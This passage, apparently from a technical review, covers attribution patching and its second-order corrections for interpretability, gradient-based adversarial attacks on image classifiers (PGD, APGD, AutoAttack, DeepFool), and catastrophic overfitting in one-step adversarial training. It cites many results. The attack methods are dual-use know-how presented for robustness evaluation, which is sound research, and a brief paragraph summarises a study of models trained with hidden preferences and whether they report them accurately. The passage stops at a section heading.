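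Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error to the network downstream of the component rather than to the component's own activation function. For neurons, their evidence is weaker than it seems. They report that a local correction of ½f″(z)δ², where f is the neuron's activation function and z is its input, left errors above 750%. As written, this formula omits how strongly the neuron's output affects the score, so the large remaining errors are weak evidence that the activation function isn't the main source.

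They also found that in Pythia-410M, the median error of attribution patching was 35.2% for neuron inputs and 4.3% for neuron outputs, even though replacing a neuron's input with its value from the other prompt has exactly the same effect as replacing its output. The two estimates differ only in whether they linearise the neuron's activation function, so this linearisation seems to cause most of the error for inputs. Patching outputs avoids that error without extra computation.

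### Results for attention heads

The main comparison covers attention heads in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. Besides the name task, it also includes recalling facts and predicting a later year after a phrase such as "from the year 1732 to the year 17". For years and facts, the second prompt is the first with one word or word fragment replaced by a random one. The metric, top-5 relative error, is the average absolute error of the estimates for the five heads with the largest true effects, divided by the range of true effects.

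| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% | 3.30% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% | 17.26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% | not run |
| GPT-2, years | 44.06% | 33.80% | 23.33% | 32.98% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, facts | 41.57% | 35.79% | 32.06% | 31.95% |
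| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% | 40.57% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.65% | 65.58% | 64.41% | 63.91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% | not run |

On the name task, five steps reduce the error by more than 80% in both GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. In Pythia-410M, one correction more than doubles the error. Zhang and Wang explain that δ is too long there for a single quadratic expansion, so the cubic and higher terms outweigh the quadratic one. The two-class loss behaves the same way at longer distances. At s = 8, the true loss is 8.00 and the linear prediction is 4.69, but adding the quadratic term gives 12.69, which is less accurate. Smaller steps prevent this overshoot because the quadratic term shrinks with the square of the step length.

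Even so, five steps in Pythia-410M leave an error of 18%, only a little below that of plain attribution patching. If the one-step error came entirely from higher-order Taylor terms and followed the 1/K² rate, five steps would reduce it about 25-fold, from 47% to 2%. The errors at one and five steps would fit a decline at that rate toward a floor of about 17%. Integrated gradients also stays above that level, with an error of 17.26% at 10 points and 18.47% at 35.

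The factual-recall errors also level off, at between 32% and 64% in the three smaller models. Curvature is an unlikely cause. Each head's path integral equals its true effect, so with enough steps the five-step correction and integrated gradients should both approach zero error. Instead, their errors level off within half a percentage point of each other in all three models, even though only the correction uses second derivatives. This suggests that both sums have nearly converged, but to something other than the measured effect. The estimates and the measurements may differ in some detail, such as which word positions they patch or which prompt they start from. Zhang and Wang don't give a cause, and until someone finds one, these numbers are poor evidence about how nonlinear factual recall is.

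### Second derivatives or more gradients?

Zhang and Wang measure compute in backward passes per head. A five-step correction takes ten, the same as integrated gradients with ten points. With ten passes each, the two methods were statistically tied on seven of nine tasks, and the correction did better on the other two, by 0.3 and 0.2 percentage points. They also report that on Pythia-410M's name task, five corrected steps had a lower error than integrated gradients with 35 points, using less than a third of the backward passes. This doesn't show an advantage for second derivatives, because integrated gradients with ten points had a lower error than either.

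Plain gradients have a smaller error bound than corrected steps if the points are well placed. With ten midpoint gradients the bound is L₃‖δ‖³/2400, and with five corrected steps it is L₃‖δ‖³/150, which is 16 times larger. If the gradients are instead taken at the start of each step, the bound falls only as 1/K. The appendix to Zhang and Wang's paper mentions "quadrature points" for integrated gradients but doesn't name the rule, so it's unclear which bound applies to their baseline. Their later paper with a colleague, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), uses Gauss-Legendre points. This rule sets both the positions and the weights of the gradients, and with four points it is exact whenever the slope along the path is a polynomial of degree seven or less.

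For a single head, measuring the effect exactly is a stronger alternative to both methods. Every step after the first needs a forward pass with the head partly patched, and the same pass with the head fully patched gives the exact effect without gradients. Even the one-step correction can take longer than an exact measurement. Zhang and colleagues timed both on an eight-billion-parameter model and found that one Hessian-vector product took as long as about 15 exact measurements, partly because they ran the exact measurements in batches of 16 and the products one at a time.

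An approximation therefore saves compute only if it handles many components together. Zhang and Wang estimate that integrated gradients for Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads would take about 25 days on one graphics processor for each task, since each head needs its own path. They describe their own correction as much cheaper because it changes all heads at once, computes a single Hessian-vector product, and reads off each head's part. But for head i, that part is

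δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ + Σ δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ, with the sum over all other heads j,

and only the first term belongs to the effect of head i alone. The rest comes from interactions with other heads. These can be large. In Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues compared each head's interactions, combined as the square root of their summed squares, with its own curvature. The median ratio rose from 5.8 for a set of 32 heads to 77 for all 1,152.

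Integrated gradients also has a joint version, which moves every component along its path at the same time. It needs only K forward and backward passes in total, but it doesn't measure the effect of changing each component alone. Suppose the score is the product of two activations, both of which change from 0 to 1. Changing either one alone has no effect, but changing both raises the score by 1, and the joint path assigns half of this increase to each. Using more steps makes these shares more accurate, but it doesn't bring them closer to the separate effects, which are zero.

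Researchers sometimes want to know how much each part of a change contributed to its total effect. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained small add-on weights in a 32-billion-parameter model so that it made choices according to hidden preferences. They then scaled the outputs of all the add-ons from off to on in small steps and used integrated gradients to divide the change in the model's predictions among them. They did this once while the model made choices and once while it described its preferences. The two sets of scores had an average cosine similarity of 0.34 in models that described themselves accurately, compared with 0.08 in models that did not. A forward pass with the add-ons fully on would have given only their total effect, whereas the extra gradients also gave each add-on's share.

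### Calibrating with a few exact measurements

Zhang and colleagues instead keep the single-gradient estimates of each component's effect, measure a few components exactly, and use the errors they find to correct the other estimates. This helps because the errors for many components tend to have the same sign on a given prompt.

In the main test, they estimated the effects of all 14,336 neurons in one layer of Gemma-2-9B with 256 exact measurements:

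1. Compute the attribution patching estimate for every neuron and sort the neurons by its size.
2. Divide the sorted list into eight equal groups and measure eight random neurons from each.
3. Take the median error of these 64 neurons and subtract it from the estimate of every unmeasured neuron.
4. Spend the other 192 measurements on the neurons with the largest estimates, and use the exact values for all measured neurons.

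The comparison method used the same computing time to measure only the neurons with the largest estimates and left the other estimates uncorrected. Calibration's average error was 17% lower on the name task, 26% lower on factual recall and 20% lower on subject-verb agreement. Calibration needs the random sample because neurons with large estimates have unrepresentative errors. When Zhang and colleagues instead measured the 256 neurons with the largest estimates and used their median error, the correction nearly doubled the average error on two of the three tasks.

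They also timed the path methods on the same model. The next table gives the results for the name task, with error measured as the sum of absolute errors divided by the sum of absolute effects.

| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| One-step correction of 256 neurons | 1.32% | 19 |
| Five-step correction of 256 neurons | 1.31% | 169 |
| Integrated gradients for 256 neurons, 4 points | 1.31% | 74 |
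| Calibration with 256 exact measurements | 0.95% | 2.7 |
| Exact patching of all 14,336 neurons | 0% | 125 |

The five-step correction of 256 neurons took longer than measuring every neuron exactly. Most of its remaining error is presumably in the neurons it did not correct, where calibration has its advantage. For these neurons, integrated gradients had the same error with eight points as with four. The errors are much smaller than those for attention heads partly because this metric covers every neuron in the layer instead of concentrating on the five components with the largest effects.

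Errors can also recur from one prompt to the next. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements of attention heads on 50 prompts, in two models with seven and eight billion parameters, and computed each measured head's average error. Subtracting these averages from the estimates on 100 new prompts reduced the error of the heads' average effects on factual recall by 75% to 79%, with no new exact measurements. On the name task, the same procedure raised the error by 52% in one of the models. The procedure favoured measuring a head on prompts where its estimate was large, and the head's error can be different on other prompts.

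## How do multi-step methods search a large neighbourhood for the worst perturbation?

When the change δ is known, a multi-step method adds up gradients along a fixed line, and with enough steps the total matches the network's true response to δ. In a search, only the radius ε is fixed. Each gradient determines where the method computes the next one, so an early gradient can lead the path into a poor part of the neighbourhood, and more steps may not correct this.

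A search returns one perturbation, and running the network on the perturbed input gives its exact loss. The worst loss in the neighbourhood is at least this high, so the search gives a lower bound on it. Over a test set, the search gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because every image whose label it changes is vulnerable, but an image that keeps its label may fail under a better search. For example, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attacked an MNIST network at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3 and measured a robust accuracy of 93.96%. The network's robust accuracy is mathematically guaranteed to be at least 93.32%, so the measurement is at most 0.64 percentage points too high.

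### Projected gradient descent

Iterated FGSM replaces FGSM's single step of size ε with several smaller ones. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the general form of this method, which *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes as arguably the most widely used attack based on gradients. Despite its name, it climbs the loss:

1. Start at x or at a random point in the neighbourhood.
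2. Compute the loss gradient at the current point.
3. Take a step of size α in the direction that the linear prediction favours. For ℓ∞ this is α times the sign of the gradient, and for ℓ2 it is α times the gradient scaled to length 1.
4. If the new point is outside the neighbourhood, move it to the nearest point inside. This is the projection. Also keep every pixel value between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

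The projection is easy to compute. For ℓ∞, it clips every entry of δ to the range from −ε to ε. For ℓ2, it scales δ down to length ε if δ is longer than that.

If the loss is exactly linear, PGD starting from x with ℓ∞ steps of ε/4 reaches FGSM's perturbation after four steps. It then stays there, because every entry of δ is at its limit and no entry of the gradient changes sign. The two methods therefore produce different perturbations only if some entries of the gradient change sign along the way.

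The steps have to be large and numerous enough to cross the neighbourhood, a distance of 2ε. Ten steps of ε/4 cover 2.5ε, but ten steps of ε/10 cover only ε, so a path that starts at one edge can't reach the opposite one.

A search that starts from x follows the same path every time, so an evaluator can instead run it from several random starting points and keep the most damaging result for each image. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), for example, uses 20 steps of size ε/4 and three random starts.

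### Repeated steps on a quadratic loss

A quadratic loss shows what the later gradients add. Let g be the gradient and H the Hessian at x, so that the gradient at x + δ is g + Hδ. Suppose the search starts at δ = 0, adds α times the current gradient at each step, and ignores the limit on the size of δ. The first gradient is g, the second is (I + αH)g, where I is the identity matrix, and the third is (I + αH)²g. After m steps the perturbation is

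δ = α Σ (I + αH)^(t−1) g, with t running from 1 to m.

Cheng, Xin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Adversarial Training of ReLU Networks Is Difficult?*, derive this result and split it along the eigenvectors of H. Moving along an eigenvector changes the gradient only along that same direction, at a rate equal to the eigenvalue λ. If g has a component γ along an eigenvector, the perturbation's component there is

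γ((1 + αλ)^m − 1)/λ.

For λ close to zero, this is about mαγ and grows linearly with m. For positive λ, it grows exponentially. For negative λ, it levels off at γ/|λ| if the steps are small enough, because the loss peaks there along that direction. The perturbation therefore starts along the gradient and turns toward the direction with the largest positive curvature. Repeatedly multiplying by I + αH is power iteration on the Hessian, the same method described in the second section for finding a Jacobian's leading singular direction.

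For example, suppose g is (1, 0.1), and the loss has no curvature along the first axis and a curvature of 5 along the second. Ten steps with α = 0.1 give δ = (1, 1.13), whereas one step with α = 1 gives (1, 0.1). The next table compares both perturbations, scaled to length 1, with the best perturbation of that length.

| Perturbation | Components | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | (0.995, 0.10) | 1.03 |
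| Ten gradient steps | (0.66, 0.75) | 2.14 |
| Best of length 1 | (0.20, 0.98) | 2.70 |

The best direction is almost at right angles to the initial gradient. The later gradients find much of the difference without anyone computing H.

Cheng and colleagues assume that no ReLU unit switches on or off during the attack, so all the curvature comes from the softmax in the loss. A two-class network then shows no drift, because its logit gap is linear and both the gradient and the only curved direction lie along the slope of that gap. Drift requires either more classes or curvature inside the network. On MNIST networks, Cheng and colleagues found that the perturbation and the gradient did grow roughly exponentially in size with the number of steps. PGD removes this growth by fixing the step size and projecting, but its direction can still turn in the same way. The formula becomes unreliable once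 the Hessian changes.

### Small steps can help or hurt

A search can get stuck on the toy network from the first section. The network's output f(t) rises from 0 at t = 0 to 0.8 at t = 0.4, falls to −0.2 at t = 1.4, then rises again with a slope of 3. The search starts at t = 0 and can take one step of the full radius or many steps of 0.25.

| Radius | Highest value in the neighbourhood | One full step | Steps of 0.25 |
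|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.7 |

The small steps go to t = 0.25 and then to t = 0.5, where f is 0.7 and the slope is −1. The next step goes back to t = 0.25, and the search alternates between these two points forever. If it returns its last point instead of its best one, an odd number of steps ends at t = 0.25, where f is only 0.5.

At radius 1.5, small steps do better than the full step because they stay near the first peak. At radius 2, the full step crosses the dip and reaches the maximum, which small steps from t = 0 never reach. Making the small steps even shorter would bring the result closer to 0.8 but no closer to 1.6.

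Random starts can solve this problem. At radius 2, small steps reach the maximum from any start to the right of 1.4, and those starts make up 15% of the neighbourhood. The probability that at least one start succeeds is therefore 56% with five random starts and 80% with ten. In an image's neighbourhood, nobody knows what share of starting points lead to the worst perturbation, so the number of restarts needed can't be calculated this way.

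### Adaptive step sizes and AutoAttack

Croce and Hein's version of PGD, Auto-PGD or APGD, chooses its own step size. It begins with steps of 2ε, long enough to cross the whole neighbourhood, and shortens them if progress is poor. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss.
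- The last check left the step size unchanged, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

After halving its step size, APGD continues from the best point it has found. Each step also repeats part of the previous movement (momentum).

The first long steps explore the neighbourhood, and the later short ones refine the best result. The search can still miss the worst perturbation. On the toy network with radius 1.5, the first step from t = 0 lands on the edge at t = 1.5, where f is 0.1, the best value so far. The slope of 3 then keeps the search at the edge, however short its steps become.

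Croce and Hein compared APGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD on 43 networks that other researchers had trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. With cross-entropy as the loss, APGD reduced robust accuracy further than the best of the six on 32 networks. Average robust accuracy was 54.0% under APGD and 54.8% under the fixed-step version that most often did best.

The choice of loss had a larger effect. Croce and Hein replaced cross-entropy with the difference of logits ratio (DLR). For a correctly classified image, the DLR loss is minus the gap between the two highest logits, divided by the gap between the highest and the third highest. Multiplying all logits by a constant leaves this ratio unchanged. Changing to the DLR loss lowered APGD's average by about 5.5 percentage points, to 48.5%, while adapting the step size had lowered it by one or two.

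AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an image as robust only if it survives all of them:

- APGD with cross-entropy.
- APGD with a DLR loss aimed at each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients.

Melamed and colleagues count 9,727 forward and backward passes per image for AutoAttack, including 5,000 for Square Attack. On 49 published networks without random components, AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one, and the difference exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them. It is still used as a standard test, for example in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). The robust accuracy it finds is only an upper bound, since MALT succeeds on some images where AutoAttack fails,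 as the third section shows.

### DeepFool

DeepFool has no fixed radius. It looks for the shortest ℓ2 perturbation that changes the label, so any perturbation it finds gives an upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary. At each point, it does the following:

1. Estimate the distance to the boundary with each rival class, using the ratio of logit gap to gradient length from the second section, and choose the nearest.
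2. Move that distance in the direction that closes the gap, plus 2% to get past the boundary.
3. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise repeat from the new point, with new gaps and gradients.

For a classifier with linear logits, the first step finds the nearest boundary exactly and always changes the label. When Szymkowiak and colleagues tested this on four ImageNet classifiers, the first step changed the label in only 8.5% to 39.4% of images, depending on the classifier.

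The first step was much less likely to change the label when it was longer than the departure scale along its own direction, at 10% tolerance. It was longer in 77% to 90% of images, and in those it changed the label 0.2% to 6.0% of the time for three classifiers and 25.5% of the time for ConvNeXt-T. In the remaining images, it changed the label 57% to 90% of the time.

A step within the tolerance can still fail because the tolerance is too loose for DeepFool. The size ratio compares squared lengths, so a ratio of 0.9 means the movement is about 5% shorter than predicted, and DeepFool's extra 2% may not make up for this.

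Later steps correct the shortfall, and more are needed where the linear range is shorter. The median number of steps was one when the first step was no longer than the departure scale, two when it was up to three times that scale, and three or four when it was more than ten times that scale. The final perturbation's length was typically within 0.6% of the minimum needed to change the label in that direction, though a shorter perturbation in another direction might also change it.

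Repeated linearisation also helps outside neural networks. *Approximate Stability Radius Analysis and Design in Linear Systems* (Rai and Katewa, 2024) estimates the smallest change to a control system's matrix that makes the system unstable. On 13 of 14 test systems, taking many small steps and recomputing the derivatives at each one came closer to the reference value than a single linear estimate did. On the other system, the small steps gave an answer 7% below the reference. The method stops only when the system has become unstable, so this result suggests that the reference, which came from another gradient-based search, was not the smallest change.

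### How much do more steps and restarts gain?

More steps can make a large difference even in a very small neighbourhood. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 42 pretrained image encoders, each with a linear classifier for 100 ImageNet classes. The ℓ2 radius ε was 0.25, or about 0.16 grey levels for a 224 by 224 image. They ran PGD from five starts with each of two step sizes, ε/4 and ε/10, and measured how many correctly classified images still had a higher logit for the correct class than for the original runner-up.

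For the transformer ViT-B/16, 60.1% of images survived ten steps but 8.4% survived 200. DINO ViT-S/16, another transformer, lost 2.0 percentage points over the same range. Seventeen of the 42 encoders lost at least 20 points, so a ten-step test can rank encoders in the wrong order.

Huang and colleagues also compared the first full-size step with its linear prediction. The step reduced the logit gap or left it unchanged in all 39,172 combinations of encoder and image. In about 93% of them, the reduction was no larger than predicted. The gradient at x therefore gave a useful direction every time, but for many images there was a much worse perturbation elsewhere in the neighbourhood.

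The total effect of a multi-step search can match the linear prediction even when the network is not close to linear along the attack. In the DeiT3 ViT-B/16 encoder, Huang and colleagues selected images with similar initial margins for which ten steps reduced the gap by an amount within 10% of the predicted maximum. For some of these images, the network was close to linear along the attack and the first step alone came close to the prediction; 91.7% of them survived 200 steps. For others, the first step fell well short and later steps made up the difference; only 33.3% of those survived 200 steps.

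Even 200 steps sometimes missed a successful perturbation that 500 steps found. Across five encoders, among images that survived 200 steps, 500 steps broke 79 of the 283 for which both the first step's shortfall and the later gain were large, and none of the 478 for which both were small.

Four adversarially trained encoders misclassified no additional images when the attack ran for 200 steps instead of ten. Their logit gaps were much larger relative to the predicted reduction than those of ordinary encoders, so a perturbation of this small radius was unlikely to change their classifications. This result doesn't show that ten steps would be enough at a radius of 4 or 8 grey levels.

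At larger ℓ∞ radii, the reported gains from extra steps often end sooner. *A Step Towards Robust Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that robust accuracy levelled off after about 20 steps at a radius of 2 grey levels. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, the loss stopped rising before the twentieth step at radii of about 26 and 51 grey levels. The choice of networks is one likely reason these results differ from Huang and colleagues'. At such radii an ordinary classifier usually fails on nearly every image within a few steps, so later steps can't show a gain. Most networks still worth testing are trained for robustness, and their gradients tend to change less.

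A loss can also level off below its maximum. Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 steps on adversarially trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, with seven fixed step sizes. The loss soon levelled off, but APGD reached a higher loss on the same networks.

Restarts help more when they differ in a useful way. Croce and Hein compared APGD from five random starts with APGD aimed at nine different wrong classes. The targeted version found a lower robust accuracy in 35 of 36 cases on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. For one ImageNet network at a radius of 4 grey levels, it found 27.7%, compared with 32.0% from random starts. Part of this gain may come from running nine attacks instead of five, and random starts usually did better on MNIST. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) instead chooses starting directions suited to each network, and shifts steps from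 images that look hard to attack to easier ones.

### How to recognise a failed search

A high robust accuracy can mean that the network is robust or that the search failed. The simplest check for a failed search is whether the gradient contains any information. One CIFAR-10 network had 81.3% accuracy on clean images and 79.7% under APGD with cross-entropy, but only 40.2% under AutoAttack. Its logits were so large that the computer rounded almost every entry of the loss gradient to zero. Dividing the logits by a constant doesn't change any predicted label, but it made ordinary PGD far more effective. An evaluator can count the zeros in the gradient, or rescale the logits and see whether the result changes.

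Another warning sign is a gradient-free search that outperforms a gradient-based one despite having less information. Square Attack found the lowest robust accuracy of AutoAttack's four attacks on eight of nine MNIST networks. For a CIFAR-10 network with a discontinuous activation function, the original paper reported 52.4% robust accuracy. The better of the two APGD attacks reduced this to 32.3%, and Square Attack reduced it to 20.4%. A longer run of Square Attack, on 500 images, reduced it to 8.0%. Some training methods also produce misleading gradients by accident, as the next section explains.

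On most networks, fixed steps of 2ε work much worse than shorter ones. Croce and Hein suggest that where the longer steps work better, the slope is a poor local guide and PGD is acting as a partly informed random search.

The search path can reveal simpler mistakes. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) checks for attacks that pass through a successful perturbation but return a later, unsuccessful one, as the toy search can. Keeping the best point fixes this. The paper also treats a lack of convergence as a failure. If the loss is still rising at the last step, the search needs more or larger steps.

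An evaluator can also increase the radius. At an ℓ∞ radius of 128 grey levels, a perturbation can turn any image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. If accuracy stays high as the radius approaches this size, the search has failed. *DRIFT* (2025) reports that a defended classifier's accuracy fell only from 76.1% at 2 grey levels to 58.6% at 20. The attack did not account for the defence, so the paper treats these figures as upper bounds on robustness.

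Huang and colleagues offer a way to decide which networks need a longer search. They measure how much more ten steps of PGD reduce the logit gap than a single full step does, and divide this by the reduction that the linear prediction gives. Encoders with a higher median ratio tended to lose more images between ten and 200 steps, with a rank correlation of 0.81. The share of images that survived ten steps had almost zero correlation with the later loss. With enough compute to retest only 11 of the 42 encoders, choosing those with the highest median ratios finds 11 of the 17 that lose at least 20 points, while choosing those that did best in the ten-step test finds five of them.

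## What goes wrong when a network is trained on one-step perturbations?

Adversarial training searches for a damaging perturbation of each training image, then adjusts the network to classify the perturbed image correctly. A training run contains millions of these searches, so shortening them saves a lot of compute. The shortest search uses a single gradient, as in FGSM. Training on these one-step perturbations often works at first and then fails abruptly. Within an epoch, the network becomes highly resistant to the one-step perturbations and loses nearly all resistance to multi-step ones.

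### A maximum inside a minimum

Adversarial training looks for network weights θ that solve

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

The inner maximum is the search problem from the previous section, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. For each batch of images, the procedure first searches for a perturbation of each image with the weights fixed. Then, with those perturbations fixed, it takes one gradient step on the weights to lower the loss at the perturbed images.

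Each step of the search takes a forward and a backward pass, and the weight update takes one more of each. Training with PGD-10 therefore needs about eleven times as much compute as ordinary training, while training with FGSM needs only twice as much. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* reports that training an ImageNet network with 30-step searches took 36 hours on 128 TPU cores.

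One step is enough if the loss is linear over the neighbourhood, which is a reasonable approximation early in training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a ResNet-18 with FGSM on CIFAR-10, at an ℓ∞ radius of 8 grey levels, and tracked its gradient alignment, the average cosine between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in the image's neighbourhood. The alignment was already 0.85 with random weights and later reached 0.95. Until the network failed, its average loss was at most 5% higher under PGD than under FGSM.

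### Catastrophic overfitting

Around epoch 23, the network's accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Gradient alignment dropped to 0.05, so gradients at nearby points were almost at right angles. In this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, the network overfits to the attack, not to the training images, and it is as vulnerable on training images as on new ones.

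FGSM training lowers the loss only at the point where the single step lands. The aim is a low loss throughout the neighbourhood, but the loss at that point can also be low because it rises near the image and falls again before the end of the step. The toy network from the first section has this shape. At a radius of 1.4, a full step from t = 0 lowers f from 0 to −0.2, so one-step training would miss the peak of 0.8 in between.

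In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, Kim, Lee and Lee (2021) looked for this shape in CIFAR-10 networks. They took images that a network classified correctly both before and after a full FGSM step, and tested 100 points along the step. In one run of one-step training, misclassified points began to appear in epoch 22, just as accuracy under PGD collapsed. The points disappeared around epoch 45 and the accuracy recovered, but both problems returned permanently after epoch 72. Networks trained with two multi-step methods never had such points.

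The same pattern appears when the size of the test perturbation varies. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) trained one CIFAR-10 network with FGSM and another with PGD-10, both at a radius of 8 grey levels, and attacked them at other radii.

| Test radius (grey levels) | FGSM-trained, accuracy under FGSM | FGSM-trained, accuracy under PGD | PGD-10-trained, accuracy under FGSM | PGD-10-trained, accuracy under PGD |
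|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 38.2% | 0.2% | 70.9% | 70.5% |
| 5 | 91.3% | 0.0% | 64.1% | 63.1% |
| 9 | 58.1% | 0.0% | 50.9% | 45.9% |
| 13 | 49.3% | 0.1% | 40.7% | 30.3% |
| 17 | 41.2% | 0.0% | 31.5% | 17.0% |

For the FGSM-trained network, a step of 3 grey levels does far more damage than a step of 5. Teymourian and colleagues call this epsilon overfitting, because the network resists perturbations of some sizes but fails at other sizes in the same direction.

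Catastrophic overfitting is a case of gradient masking, in which damaging perturbations exist but the network's gradients don't lead an attack to them. Once catastrophic overfitting sets in, the training perturbations do little harm, so the network is in effect training on clean images. A weak multi-step test can also miss the problem. In one run in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026), accuracy under three PGD steps of 2 grey levels rose to 86% while accuracy under PGD-10 collapsed.

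### How many steps does training need?

*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* defines a measure of how far the loss is from linear around an image:

γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of |L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ·∇L(x)|.

γ is the largest absolute linearisation error in the neighbourhood. FGSM chooses an allowed perturbation that maximises the linear prediction of the loss. The true loss after the FGSM step is at most γ below that prediction. The true loss at the worst perturbation is at most γ above its own prediction, which is no higher than FGSM's. FGSM therefore comes within 2γ of the inner maximum.

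The researchers trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8 grey levels, varying the number of PGD steps in the inner search. They estimated γ on training images with a separate 50-step search, and measured robust accuracy with a strong attack that targets every class.

| PGD steps in training | γ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 10 | 84.4% | 0.0% |
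| 2 | about 10 | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| 4 | about 0.1 | 87.7% | 45.9% |
| 8 | about 0.1 | 87.2% | 46.0% |
| 16 | about 0.1 | 86.8% | 46.1% |

A ten-class network that assigns equal probability to every class has a loss of 2.3, so an error of 10 makes the linear prediction useless somewhere in the neighbourhood. With γ at 0.1, a single FGSM step would come within about 0.2 of the worst loss. One step is therefore nearly enough to attack the networks trained with four or more steps, but not a network trained with one.

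Two steps are sometimes enough. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's two-step training reached a robust accuracy of 48.4% at the same radius, with a smaller network. They used sign steps of ε/2 instead of the Adam optimiser, and trained for 30 epochs on a learning-rate schedule that they think can act like early stopping. At 16 grey levels, the same method averaged 9.9% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 14 points, while ten-step training reached 33.2%. The number of steps needed thus depends on the radius and the details of training.

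### The risk grows with the radius

With the same ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, plain FGSM training works up to a radius of about 6 grey levels, but at 8 it ends with a robust accuracy of 0.02%. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the limit is about 4. On ImageNet, FGSM training of a ResNet-50 worked at 2, 4 and 6 grey levels, although each result comes from a single run.

A larger radius makes the step longer, which leaves more room for the loss to rise and fall before the step ends. Very little of the network has to change for this to happen. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse at 10 grey levels in a network with one convolutional layer of four filters. During training, one filter became an edge detector that strongly amplified fine noise, so a small perturbation switched many of its ReLU units on or off. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from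 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

### Random starts and larger noise

In 2020, Wong, Rice and Kolter proposed an early repair that starts from a random point in the neighbourhood, takes a sign step of 1.25ε and clips the result back to the neighbourhood. On CIFAR-10, this raises the largest perturbation at which training works from 6 to 9 grey levels, but at 10 the robust accuracy is zero. On ImageNet at 6 grey levels, robust accuracy collapsed to 0.1% with random starts, while plain FGSM kept 20.6%.

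Wong and colleagues suggested that random starts help because they make the training perturbations more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by moving every PGD-10 training perturbation to a corner of the neighbourhood, where each input value changes by exactly ε. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD-10, so multi-step training works about as well without the extra variety.

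They argue that random starts help by making the perturbation smaller. Clipping cancels part of the movement, and the root-mean-square change per value is

√(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε)),

where α is the step size. For ε = 8 and α = 10 grey levels, this is 7.1. They then trained with plain FGSM steps of 7 grey levels and no randomness, stopping each run before any collapse. Robust accuracy at 8 grey levels was 45.4%, almost the same as the 45.6% with random starts and well above the 36.4% with full steps.

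However, perturbation size can't explain why N-FGSM, a method from 2022, avoids collapse on CIFAR-10 at radii where smaller random starts fail. N-FGSM adds noise of up to 2ε to every value, takes a step of ε and doesn't clip the result to the neighbourhood. If the noise is independent of the gradient's signs, the perturbations have a root-mean-square size of about 1.5ε, much larger than FGSM's. Teymourian and colleagues attribute N-FGSM's success to the variety of perturbation sizes, because a dip in the loss at one distance is then no longer enough to keep the training loss low.

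The table compares these methods with SORA, which Teymourian and colleagues developed. The sizes for N-FGSM and SORA are calculated by assuming independent noise and ignoring the limits on pixel values.

| Training attack | Starting noise | Step per value | Clipped to the neighbourhood | Root-mean-square size at ε = 8 | Largest tested radius without collapse, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | none | ε | yes | 8 | 6 |
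| Random start | up to ε | 1.25ε | yes | 7 | 9 |
| N-FGSM | up to 2ε | ε | no | 12 | 16 |
| SORA | up to ε | random, up to 2ε | no | 10 | 16 |

The two explanations are compatible. A shorter step stays where the linear prediction is more accurate, and varying the step exposes the network to more of the neighbourhood. The corner experiment shows only that variety is unnecessary when the attack takes ten steps and can adjust to changes in the gradient.

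N-FGSM can still fail on other data. On PathMNIST, a set of small colour images of bowel tissue, its robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8 grey levels was 1.9%. The best step size may also differ between datasets. Halving N-FGSM's step raised accuracy under PGD-10 from 18.8% to 37.1% on PathMNIST, but lowered it from 48.7% to 39.8% on CIFAR-10.

### Choosing the step size from the gradients

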